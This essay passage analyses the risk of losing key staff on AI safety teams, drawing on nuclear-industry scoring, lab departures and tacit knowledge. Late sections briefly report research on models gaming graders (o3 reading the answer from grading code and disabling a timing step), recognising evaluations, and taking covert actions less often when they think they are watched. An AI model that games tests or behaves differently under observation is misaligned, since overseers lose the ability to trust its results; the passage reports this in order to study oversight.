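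AI weakens the link between writing code and understanding it. When an AI agent writes a module and a human merges it, Wheeler points out in *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), the record may credit a person who understands all of it or none. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor is meaningless for such code and that no reweighting can fix it. Wheeler doesn't support this conclusion with measurements, and it probably goes too far, since someone who has merged a hundred changes to a file is still likely to know it better than someone who has never opened it.

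Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated a milder version of the problem. In 24 popular projects, they credited ChatGPT with part of what developers had written in 10 to 50% of the files. Most of the scenarios measurably changed the expertise scores or truck factors. The simulation assumes that people learn less from code they copy, so it isn't evidence that they do.

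*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) estimated bus factors for 189.9 million projects and found that the estimates are too high when developers use several names or email addresses, because one person's work looks like the work of several people. A safety team that lists job titles would make the same mistake when one person holds several of them.

### Scoring people as nuclear plants do

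The map shows which people a team depends on but doesn't rank them by urgency. The nuclear industry has a scoring method for this. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the United States, began developing it in 1999 because so many of its workers were close to retirement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later recommended the method to nuclear plants generally, and its *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) explains it in detail. The method is still in use. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity company, has a risk matrix built on the method's two factors.

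Each employee gets an attrition factor for how soon they will probably leave and a position factor for how hard they would be to replace.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year from now | Critical, with some documentation or some duplication at other sites; 2–4 years |
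| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; recruits take 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by clear procedures; under a year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common; recruits need little training |

Multiplying the two gives a total out of 25. A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a replacement plan with due dates. At 16 to 19, managers should make a staffing plan, and at 10 to 15 they should think ahead about how to fill the post. Below 10, they need only recognise what the position does and decide whether it will need a replacement. (Since both factors are whole numbers, the only totals possible in the top two bands are 25, 20 and 16.)

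Assuming that A has written little down, A's position factor is 5 because nobody else on the team can judge results or stop a launch. If A plans to leave next year, the total is 25 and the team should act at once. If A has no plans to leave, the total is 5, which puts A in the lowest band with people the company could replace through a job advert.

The IAEA deals with this through a separate rule that anyone with a position factor of 5 should get a knowledge retention plan, whatever their total. Boyles (2008), in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*, presented TVA's scores for 2007, when 48 positions, or 0.4%, had a position factor of 5. Thirty of the 48 had an attrition factor of 1, which put them in the lowest band, and only nine reached the top one. Ranking people only by the product of the two factors would have given low priority to most of those whom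 managers had rated hardest to replace.

I expect the rule to matter even more than the total for an AI safety team, because the attrition scale suits people who know years ahead when they will retire. The chance of a sudden resignation needs a different kind of estimate. John Schulman, for example, left OpenAI less than twelve weeks after taking over its alignment work.

Training E would lower A's position factor to 4 or perhaps 3, so if A then gave notice, the total would be 20 or 15 instead of 25. But the position scale is based largely on years of training, which suits judgement better than mandate. E might need years to learn to judge results as well as A does, while a manager could immediately give E the power to stop a launch. A single score for A hides that difference, so it makes sense to score each of A's functions separately.

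The IAEA also recommends a matrix of people and competences. It is much like the six-person map, but it also records how many people each competence needs and who is due to leave. In the IAEA's example, a unit needs two people for licensing and has three, but two of them will move within six months. The six-person map would benefit from both additions. If A left, D could still write the launch report and deal with evaluators, but perhaps not both in the same week.

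### How maps mislead

People are poor judges of their own performance. Wheeler cites a METR trial in which experienced developers took about 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them roughly 20% faster. The trial measured speed, not the ability to cover for a colleague, but it is a good reason not to fill in a map by asking people what they could do. The date someone last did the task alone is better evidence. If E has only sat beside A while A judged results, E's name should come off that line, and the team's bus factor falls from 2 back to 1. The same happens if C hasn't run the tests since B rebuilt them.

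Dates also help because knowledge fades. Jabrayilzade and colleagues surveyed 269 engineers, whose median estimate was that knowledge of a file halves in four months, though they disagreed widely. Holidays provide further evidence at no cost. If everyone waited for A to come back before trusting a result, A is the only cover, whatever the map shows. (Whether E's judgement is any good is a separate matter, and needs a test of its own.)

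Managers can make the opposite mistake and think a star is irreplaceable. *Knowledge Retention*, the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) overview of its programme, describes a systems engineer called "Ron" whose expertise plant managers feared losing. When they checked, they found two or three other engineers who knew each of his systems nearly as well. The IAEA warns that managers often give high performers too high a position factor, and recommends that the management team review the ratings together. Boyles likewise reported that TVA had less knowledge at risk than it had suspected. Overrating a star wastes some effort on training and documentation, but overrating a deputy is worse because the team may not find out until the key person has gone.

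Lists of functions also leave out informal and infrequent work. At TVA, a steamfitter foreman, "Byron", could assess corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a wrench and listening, a skill unlikely to have been in his job description. Another employee, "Donna", was the expert on several critical reports that the company prepared only once a year, so a list of a typical week's tasks would have missed them. On a safety team, the list might leave out the role of the colleague junior researchers go to first when a result looks wrong.

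The IAEA tells managers to count informal roles and side duties, and suggests consulting colleagues and the people who depend on the employee's work. A safety team could ask the engineers who receive its warnings whom they actually call. TVA also asked employees what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day left. The team adds any task it finds this way to the list and recalculates its bus factor.

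Showing people the map can cause problems. Engineers told Jabrayilzade and colleagues that those named as key might come to feel irreplaceable, that others might feel undervalued, and that people on a project with a low bus factor might get discouraged and leave. One suggested showing the full results only to management. But colleagues are the most likely to notice a false entry, and everyone in a team of six probably already knows who A is.

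## Estimating how likely a loss is

The team needs to estimate the probability that A will be gone within a year or two. An attrition score based on A's current plans isn't enough, because safety staff can resign, change teams or lose their jobs at a few weeks' notice. The team can start from the rate at which people leave similar employers and adjust it for what it knows about A.

### A starting rate

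SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through online professional profiles. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a constant rate and a share $r$ remains after two years, the yearly chance of leaving is $1-\sqrt{r}$, or about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta.

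These rates predate 2026 and cover whole companies, where most people don't work on safety. Someone who moved to another team also counts as retained, though the old team may have lost that person just as completely. The rates also average over good and bad years. If Kokotajlo's count is right, OpenAI's safety staff shrank by nearly half in about eight months of 2024. The calculations below assume a 25% chance per year of losing a given key person, which is higher than any of the company averages but plausible.

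### Disagreement and better offers

Safety staff who publicly explain their departures often cite a disagreement with management. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, which looked at resignations from OpenAI up to late 2024, found that people often mentioned changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety. Public statements probably exaggerate how common this cause is, because people who quit on principle generally have more reason to publish an essay about it than people who leave for much higher pay.

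David Robinson did publish an essay. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. (This is weaker evidence of high turnover than it sounds. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees in January 2023 and has since grown to thousands, so anyone who joined that spring would have been there longer than most colleagues even if nobody had ever quit.)

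Robinson led safety transparency in Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI that tests models and helps decide whether to release them. His team turned technical findings into documents that outsiders could understand (程, 2026, *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*). The main ones were system cards, reports of several dozen pages on how OpenAI trained and tested a new model, what dangerous things the model could do, and what risks remained after the company added safeguards. Robinson oversaw these reports for 12 launches. He was also the main drafter of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards OpenAI requires as models become more dangerous.

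Former OpenAI safety lead David Robinson wrote in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this had become too risky as its models grew more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its own AI agents from attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that his colleagues were smart and hard-working but that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted laboratories to work like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International,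 2026). A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply listed measures, while Robinson's complaint was about culture, so they could both be accurate. The week his essay appeared, OpenAI had shelved a launch because the model failed the company's own safety tests. A manager can't count on one cautious decision to keep a key person who has been unhappy about a dozen earlier decisions.

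A team may get some warning of this kind of departure. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two people who still worked there publicly agreed with him. They may well stay for years, but each is probably more likely to leave than the company's average of 11% suggests.

Evidence on people leaving for better offers mostly shows where they went, with little about why. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Pay might explain some of that difference, and so might Anthropic's reputation for caution, which can make an offer more attractive to a safety researcher. People also move in groups. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had returned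 to OpenAI in a wave of departures from Murati's startup, Thinking Machines. They weren't safety staff, but a rival that wants a safety team's whole line of research also has reason to hire several of the team's members at once.

Money can also make it easier to leave without a new job. People who have sold their shares can afford to act on a disagreement that others have to put up with. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold, though this proves nothing about Robinson's motives. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market in September. If a listing lets a whole team sell at about the same time, several people may become freer to leave in the same few months.

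### Burnout

People rarely give burnout as a public reason for leaving, and even a long resignation letter may not settle why someone left. On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, publicly posted the two-page resignation letter he had shared with his colleagues. In it he listed his work at the company, including research on chatbots that flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

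He wrote that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, including AI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quoted his remark that at Anthropic he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. But he didn't name any decision he objected to or anyone he blamed. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

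Sharma may have left because of a disagreement with management, exhaustion, a change of vocation or a combination of these. He didn't say he was burned out, and his plan to study poetry is no reason to assume he was. His colleagues might have known more, but someone watching only for public quarrels and rival job offers would have had no reason to expect him to leave.

There is no sound survey of burnout among AI safety staff, so the best evidence on how strongly burnout predicts departures comes from other jobs. In *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden*, Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues (2018) surveyed 472 doctors at two Stanford hospitals and checked two years later who had left. Of the 26% who had reported burnout, about 21% had left, compared with about 10% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted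 for specialty, working hours, anxiety and depression.

Doubling the starting departure rate for someone who is clearly exhausted seems like a reasonable first guess. At a company with Anthropic's retention, that would raise the rate from 11% to 22%. But doctors differ from AI researchers in many ways, and a burned-out researcher with several job offers might leave sooner than a burned-out surgeon.

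Asking people whether they intend to leave may be more informative. In the survey, 28% of the doctors said they meant to leave within two years, and they were more than three times as likely to do so as the rest. More than half of them still stayed, since only 13% of all the doctors left. The hospitals used a third party to match the survey answers with the departures, and a safety team should probably do something similar, because a researcher who is talking to a rival has little reason to tell the manager who sets their budget.

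### Dismissal and reassignment

Asking A about A's plans won't help predict a dismissal, because the company makes that decision. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, in early January 2026. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. An outsider can't tell who is right, but the dispute matters somewhat for estimating risk, because staff who believe she was fired for objecting may object less or start looking for other jobs.

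Dismissals are probably less common than resignations, though OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in October 2026. A team of six has far too short a history to estimate the dismissal rate from its own experience, so it might guess 1% a year for A, and more if A is in an open dispute with an executive. Even a 1% risk is worth including in the estimate, because dismissal usually leaves no notice period for handing over work.

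Reassignment is easy to overlook because the person still works at the company. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In 2024 the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managing the daily work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. When Candela stepped down in 2025, the team had lost two leaders in about a year and a half. SignalFire's method would have counted Mądry as retained.

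Two heads of one team are a tiny sample, but their cases suggest estimating the chance that a post changes hands separately from the chance that its holder leaves the company, because senior safety posts seem to be exposed to reorganisations as well as other causes of turnover. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving as part of another reorganisation. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the company planned to give the job to an executive who would oversee both research and safety.

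### One exit leads to others

Rosie Campbell resigned from OpenAI in late 2024, also after about three and a half years. She told colleagues on Slack that she had always been driven by the mission of safe and beneficial AGI. After her close colleague Miles Brundage left and the AGI Readiness team ended, she thought she could pursue that mission better elsewhere. In another passage, quoted by Futurism, she said she was unsettled by changes over the past year and by "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". In January 2025 another safety researcher, Steven Adler, announced that he had left as well. He called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

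Campbell's message is unusually direct evidence that one person's departure contributed to another's. It doesn't show how much, because she mentioned Brundage's resignation and the team's dissolution together. The resignation could have influenced her through friendship and lost support, while the dissolution affected everyone on the team, whether or not they were friends. A team estimating its risk needs to allow for both kinds of effect.

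*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality firm. People were more likely to quit if their colleagues were looking for other work or had weak ties to the job, even after accounting for their own attachment to it. A shared cause that the study didn't measure, such as a bad manager, could explain some of this. The effect is unlikely to be much weaker in a safety team, because when a respected colleague quits over lost trust in the company, the others lose a friend and also gain a reason to doubt the company.

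A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose A and E can both judge test results, each has a 25% chance of leaving in a year, and nobody replaces them. If their decisions are independent, both are gone within two years with probability 19%. If one leaving in the first year doubles the other's chance of leaving in the second, the figure rises to 29%. (The doubling is an assumption and doesn't come from the bank and hospitality study.)

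Departures can also cluster without one causing another. In the week Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and two cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left xAI. Their stated reasons had little in common. If 15% of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety leave their jobs each year, that is 90 departures, or nearly two a week, not counting anyone outside the field. Some weeks will have four exits that make the news, especially when reporters are looking for them. Several exits from one team in a few months are much harder to explain by chance.

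A reorganisation can remove a whole team even if no member influences another to leave. OpenAI's record gives a crude estimate of how often this happens. Between July 2023 and December 2026, the company broke up at least four teams concerned with safety or its mission: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, the seven-person mission alignment team (also reported by Tech Brew), and Preparedness. If OpenAI had five such teams on average during that period, each had about a 23% chance of being broken up in a given year. If it had fifteen, the chance was about 8%.

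OpenAI probably reorganises its safety work more than most companies, and a team's functions can survive its breakup. When OpenAI split up its Preparedness team in 2026, senior staff in other teams took over biological and cyber risks separately, and nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. For a team in a large AI company, a 10% yearly chance of an event that removes everyone who can perform a function therefore seems plausible, though perhaps a little high. A small nonprofit may avoid reorganisations, but it can lose everybody at once if its main funder withdraws.

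### What a second or third holder adds

To estimate the chance of losing A, the team multiplies together A's chances of staying despite each cause and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose it guesses that in the next year there is a 10% chance of losing A over a disagreement, 8% to a better offer, 4% to burnout, 1% through dismissal and 5% through reassignment. A's chance of still being there is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 75%, so the chance of loss is about 25%. These inputs are invented, and a real team's would be guesses too, but listing them separately helps the team ask which causes would probably lead to losing E as well.

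If people leave independently of one another, a backup is very effective. Someone with a 75% chance of staying each year has a 56% chance of staying two years (0.75 × 0.75), and so a 44% chance of being gone by then. With one backup and no replacements, the chance that both people are gone is 0.4375², or 19%. With two backups, the chance that all three are gone is 8%.

Now add a 10% yearly chance of a common-cause loss, such as a reorganisation that removes everyone. The function survives two years only if no such event happens in either year (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) and at least one holder stays anyway. For $n$ holders, the chance of losing the function is

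$$P_n = 1 - 0.81\,(1 - 0.4375^n)$$

| Holders in the team | Lost within two years, independent exits only | With a 10% yearly common-cause loss added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 35% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 4% | 22% |
| Very many | about 0% | 19% |

A third holder cuts the risk by more than half, from 19% to 8%, when exits are independent, but by only a quarter, from 35% to 26%, when there is a common cause. Training within the team cannot bring the risk in the second case below 19%, because the common cause removes A along with every colleague who learned A's job.

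The table may count some losses twice, because the 25% already included reassignment and some of A's disagreements with management would be E's too. If 25% is A's total yearly risk and 10 points of it come from events that hit the whole team, the remaining risk is about 17% a year. The chance of losing the function is then 44% with one holder, 27% with two and 21% with three. A second holder helps more than in the table and a third helps less, but adding holders still can't bring the chance below 19%.

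Better retention doesn't change that limit either. At a company with Anthropic's figures, where 20% of recruits leave within two years, the probability that two independent holders would both leave in that time is 4%, but adding the common cause raises it to 22%. When individuals rarely leave, events that affect the whole team account for more of the remaining risk, so a team with very low turnover may be less safe than it looks.

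Replacing people quickly helps somewhat. If the team trains a replacement by the end of any year in which it loses a holder, the function lapses only when both holders leave in the same year. That lowers the two-year risk for a pair from 19% to 12% without the common cause, but only from 35% to 29% with it.

Adding a third person at another organisation reduces the risk more than adding one to the same team. Suppose two people in the team can judge test results and a third works elsewhere, with the same 25% yearly chance of leaving and a separate 10% yearly chance of a common-cause loss there. The chance that all three are gone within two years is 0.345 × 0.544, or 19%, about the same as with an unlimited number of colleagues in one team. This assumes that losses at the two organisations are independent. If both depend on the same funder, or the outside person would resign over the same decision,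 the figure moves back towards the 26% for three people in one team.

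## Working out what cannot be written down, and what its loss costs

Once a team has estimated its chance of losing A, it still needs to estimate how much damage the loss would do. That depends partly on what A can write down. A can easily document where the test scripts are and how to run them, but may be unable to explain why one set of good scores looks believable and another doesn't.

### Two reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

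Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Riders rely on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and they ride worse if they attend to the movements. He thought that experts recognise things in much the same way. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside how to apply the list to a patient. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

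Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to put them fully into words. In his account, the teacher's words work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to connect them to the task, and through that effort the pupil discovers something the teacher couldn't say. If he is right, A's successor could read an excellent handover document and still have to discover part of the job alone.

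The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had made the subject more mysterious than it needed to be. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks people could in principle spell it out. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group with shared standards, and he sees no way of spelling it out in the foreseeable future. His example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how much variation is acceptable in the bread takes someone who knows what people expect of bread.

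Somatic knowledge hardly matters for people who work at a keyboard, but the other two kinds matter a lot. Those two feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge in either case. So if newcomers keep having to ask A about something, that doesn't show it can't be written down, because it may be that nobody has ever asked A to write it down.

### Laboratories that tried to copy a laser

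In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how other laboratories learned to build it. Collins found seven laboratories in Britain that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them and later at five in North America. He could easily check whether a laboratory had learned by seeing whether its laser worked.

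Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had already built one, or had a member who had spent time there. Four of the 12 main links through which the skill spread involved somebody moving for a longer period. Builders also told him of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser.

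Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove you had done something but never enough to let others do it. Other details were left out because nobody thought to mention them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a large, heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, where the longer lead would stop the laser from working.

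Even the people who built working lasers didn't fully understand them. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

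The study has no comparison group of equally skilled laboratories that were denied all contact, and Collins acknowledged that somebody might still build the laser from publications. He also chose a new experimental device partly because it would illustrate his argument well. Most importantly, he later said that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. Once somebody knows that the capacitor lead matters, one sentence is enough to pass it on. By the time he wrote, there was an article with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it. (Its first step was to telephone the article's authors to ask whether the measurements were really correct.)

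A later case shows roughly how much contact it can take to pass on a skill like this. Russian physicists had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time, with a "quality factor" of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group in Glasgow trying to repeat the result. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the group still failed. He returned in 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. The skill had transferred, because a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

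The Glasgow group trusted the Russian result well before they reproduced it, because they had watched the Russian physicist work. They still trusted it after they spent three weeks failing to get a high reading from a crystal he had left them, and he then told them the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They turned out to be right. But someone who learns by working beside A may pick up A's confidence along with A's skill, and in a safety team that confidence could be misplaced.

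### Forgetting how to make a warhead

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that people could partly forget how to design nuclear weapons. The basic physics is public and would survive. But if designers stopped designing and testing for long enough, their judgement would disappear with them, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it.

Part of the evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. Physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well by early 1943, and one future Nobel laureate thought building it would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Some had come to purify plutonium, but many were solving practical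 problems that had looked simple in theory, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

By the late 1980s, designers had programs of up to a million lines to predict how a nuclear weapon would behave. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs left out major pieces of physics and always needed checking against real explosions. They considered a prediction fairly good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. Sometimes a program was right and nobody knew why. Designers therefore learned when to trust a program partly by seeing its predictions tested in real explosions, which they could no longer do after the United States ended underground testing in 1992.

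The argument has limits. The difficulty of building the first bomb is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to build one again, since the second group would know it was possible and have many of the first group's records. The designers also had a professional interest in saying that tests were indispensable. Still, their position resembles that of a safety researcher deciding whether to believe a model's reassuring scores.

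The United States has had to relearn how to make one warhead material, code-named Fogbank. In 2009 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what had gone wrong. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The agency had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By 2000, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

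The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and had a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice, experiment in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, the pilot plant lost its funding for a time, and the agency stopped work on the substitute until 2007. In March 2007 it found problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

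The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited. The GAO mainly blamed poor risk management, and noted that the factory's opening was delayed by almost exactly as long as the warhead. Lost knowledge therefore doesn't account for the full $69 million, since the agency might have relearned the process on schedule if it had had the planned two years of practice.

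In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied ever losing the recipe but conceded that the retirements had made it harder to restart production. By then it was making Fogbank that it considered at least as good as the original.

The recipe was incomplete in a way that the old staff couldn't have corrected from memory. According to a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the modern process removed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group NukeWatch, also highlights the impurity. Fogbank needed it, but the people who first made the material hadn't known that.

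An exit interview would therefore not have revealed that the impurity mattered. If the factory had kept running, new workers would probably have gone on using the impure ingredient and made good Fogbank without knowing why it worked. After the break in production, the agency had to discover the impurity's role by experiment.

### The case that most of it is merely unwritten

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that people used the word "tacit" far too freely, and that someone could write down much of what they called tacit if it were worth the effort. Somebody has to develop a vocabulary, write the document and keep it up to date. This is worthwhile when many people will read the document and the subject changes slowly.

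They also described a "displaced codebook", a set of manuals that a group has learned so thoroughly that nobody opens them any more. A visitor who sees no manuals may conclude that none exist. The three economists allowed that some knowledge might be impossible to express, but thought it had little bearing on economics, because nobody can choose whether to write it down.

Someone planning a handover needs to know which knowledge is merely unwritten and which can't be written down. The person leaving can spend next week writing down the first kind, but their successor will need months beside them to learn the second, or will have to learn it by doing the work.

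The economists' view fits much of the laser case, and detailed records can be worth keeping. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that records from Rocky Flats, a closed factory that made thousands of plutonium warhead cores and documented every process in detail, still help it make better decisions. The laboratory still employs people who know enough about plutonium to use those records.

Their view also explains why small safety teams write so little down. Suppose explaining A's checks would take A 10 days and save a successor 40. There is a 44% chance that A will leave within two years, and by then half of the explanation will be out of date. The expected saving is 0.44 × 40 × 0.5, or about 9 days, which is less than the 10 days A would spend. A team that counts only working time will therefore reasonably skip the explanation. It should decide differently if it also counts the chance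 that a successor without the explanation approves an unsafe model.

AI raises the value of writing things down, because AI agents can read the documents too. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, make this argument about chip design, where experienced engineers know many things they haven't written down, such as why a particular exception to a timing rule is safe. They want companies to record constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria in a form AI can read, because AI can't use knowledge that nobody has recorded. They call the loss "binary" when an engineer leaves without recording this knowledge, which seems too strong, since colleagues usually remember some of it. They offer no measurements. They also say designers need to have struggled with certain problems themselves before they can judge an AI's solution, so even they don't expect documents to replace experience.

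### What alignment researchers find hard to write down

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments *research taste*. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), John Schulman, who briefly took over OpenAI's alignment work four years later, wrote that choosing the right problems matters even more than technical skill. He thought people develop this taste by watching which ideas prosper and which are forgotten. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models, uses the term more broadly in *My Research Process* (2025) to mean the intuitions that guide any open-ended research decision. He finds research taste slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether a decision was good, and a researcher completes a limited number of projects.

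A can write down some of this. A list of abandoned experiments, with the reason for dropping each one, would save a successor from repeating them. The list would help less in choosing between two promising experiments that nobody has tried.

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, also involves both kinds of knowledge. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, instead found the correct answer inside the grading software and switched off a step needed for accurate timing. The score alone looked excellent. Once someone notices a trick like this, the team can describe it, search for it automatically and stop depending on the person who found it. But the team still needs people who can notice the next trick, which may look quite different.

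It is harder still to know when to suspect that a model got a good result because it realised it was being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Current models are probably better at this.

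Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, and that the trained model more often mentioned being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. A team can write a rule to count such mentions and repeat the test in a more realistic setting, but there is no rule for how far to discount the 0.4% if a model recognises tests without mentioning it.

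Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together. A team can use them to sort what A knows. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example in a safety team | Would it help to ask A to write more? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: A withholds it, or had no room for it | A leaves the most dangerous prompts out of the shared folder | Yes, if A may share them |
| Mismatched salience: A doesn't realise that others need to hear it | A always clears the model's memory between tests and assumes that everyone does | Yes, once someone asks the right question |
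| Ostensive: A can show it but not describe it | A can point to suspicious passages in a transcript | Partly, if A marks up examples |
| Unrecognised: A doesn't know that it matters | A reads the longest transcripts first, which happens to catch most errors | Not until someone notices |
| Uncognised: nobody knows how people do it | A senses that an answer is too smooth | Probably not |

Asking A to write more works well for the first two rows. The last three require somebody to watch A work, and perhaps to work with A for some time.

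### Whether alignment gives enough feedback

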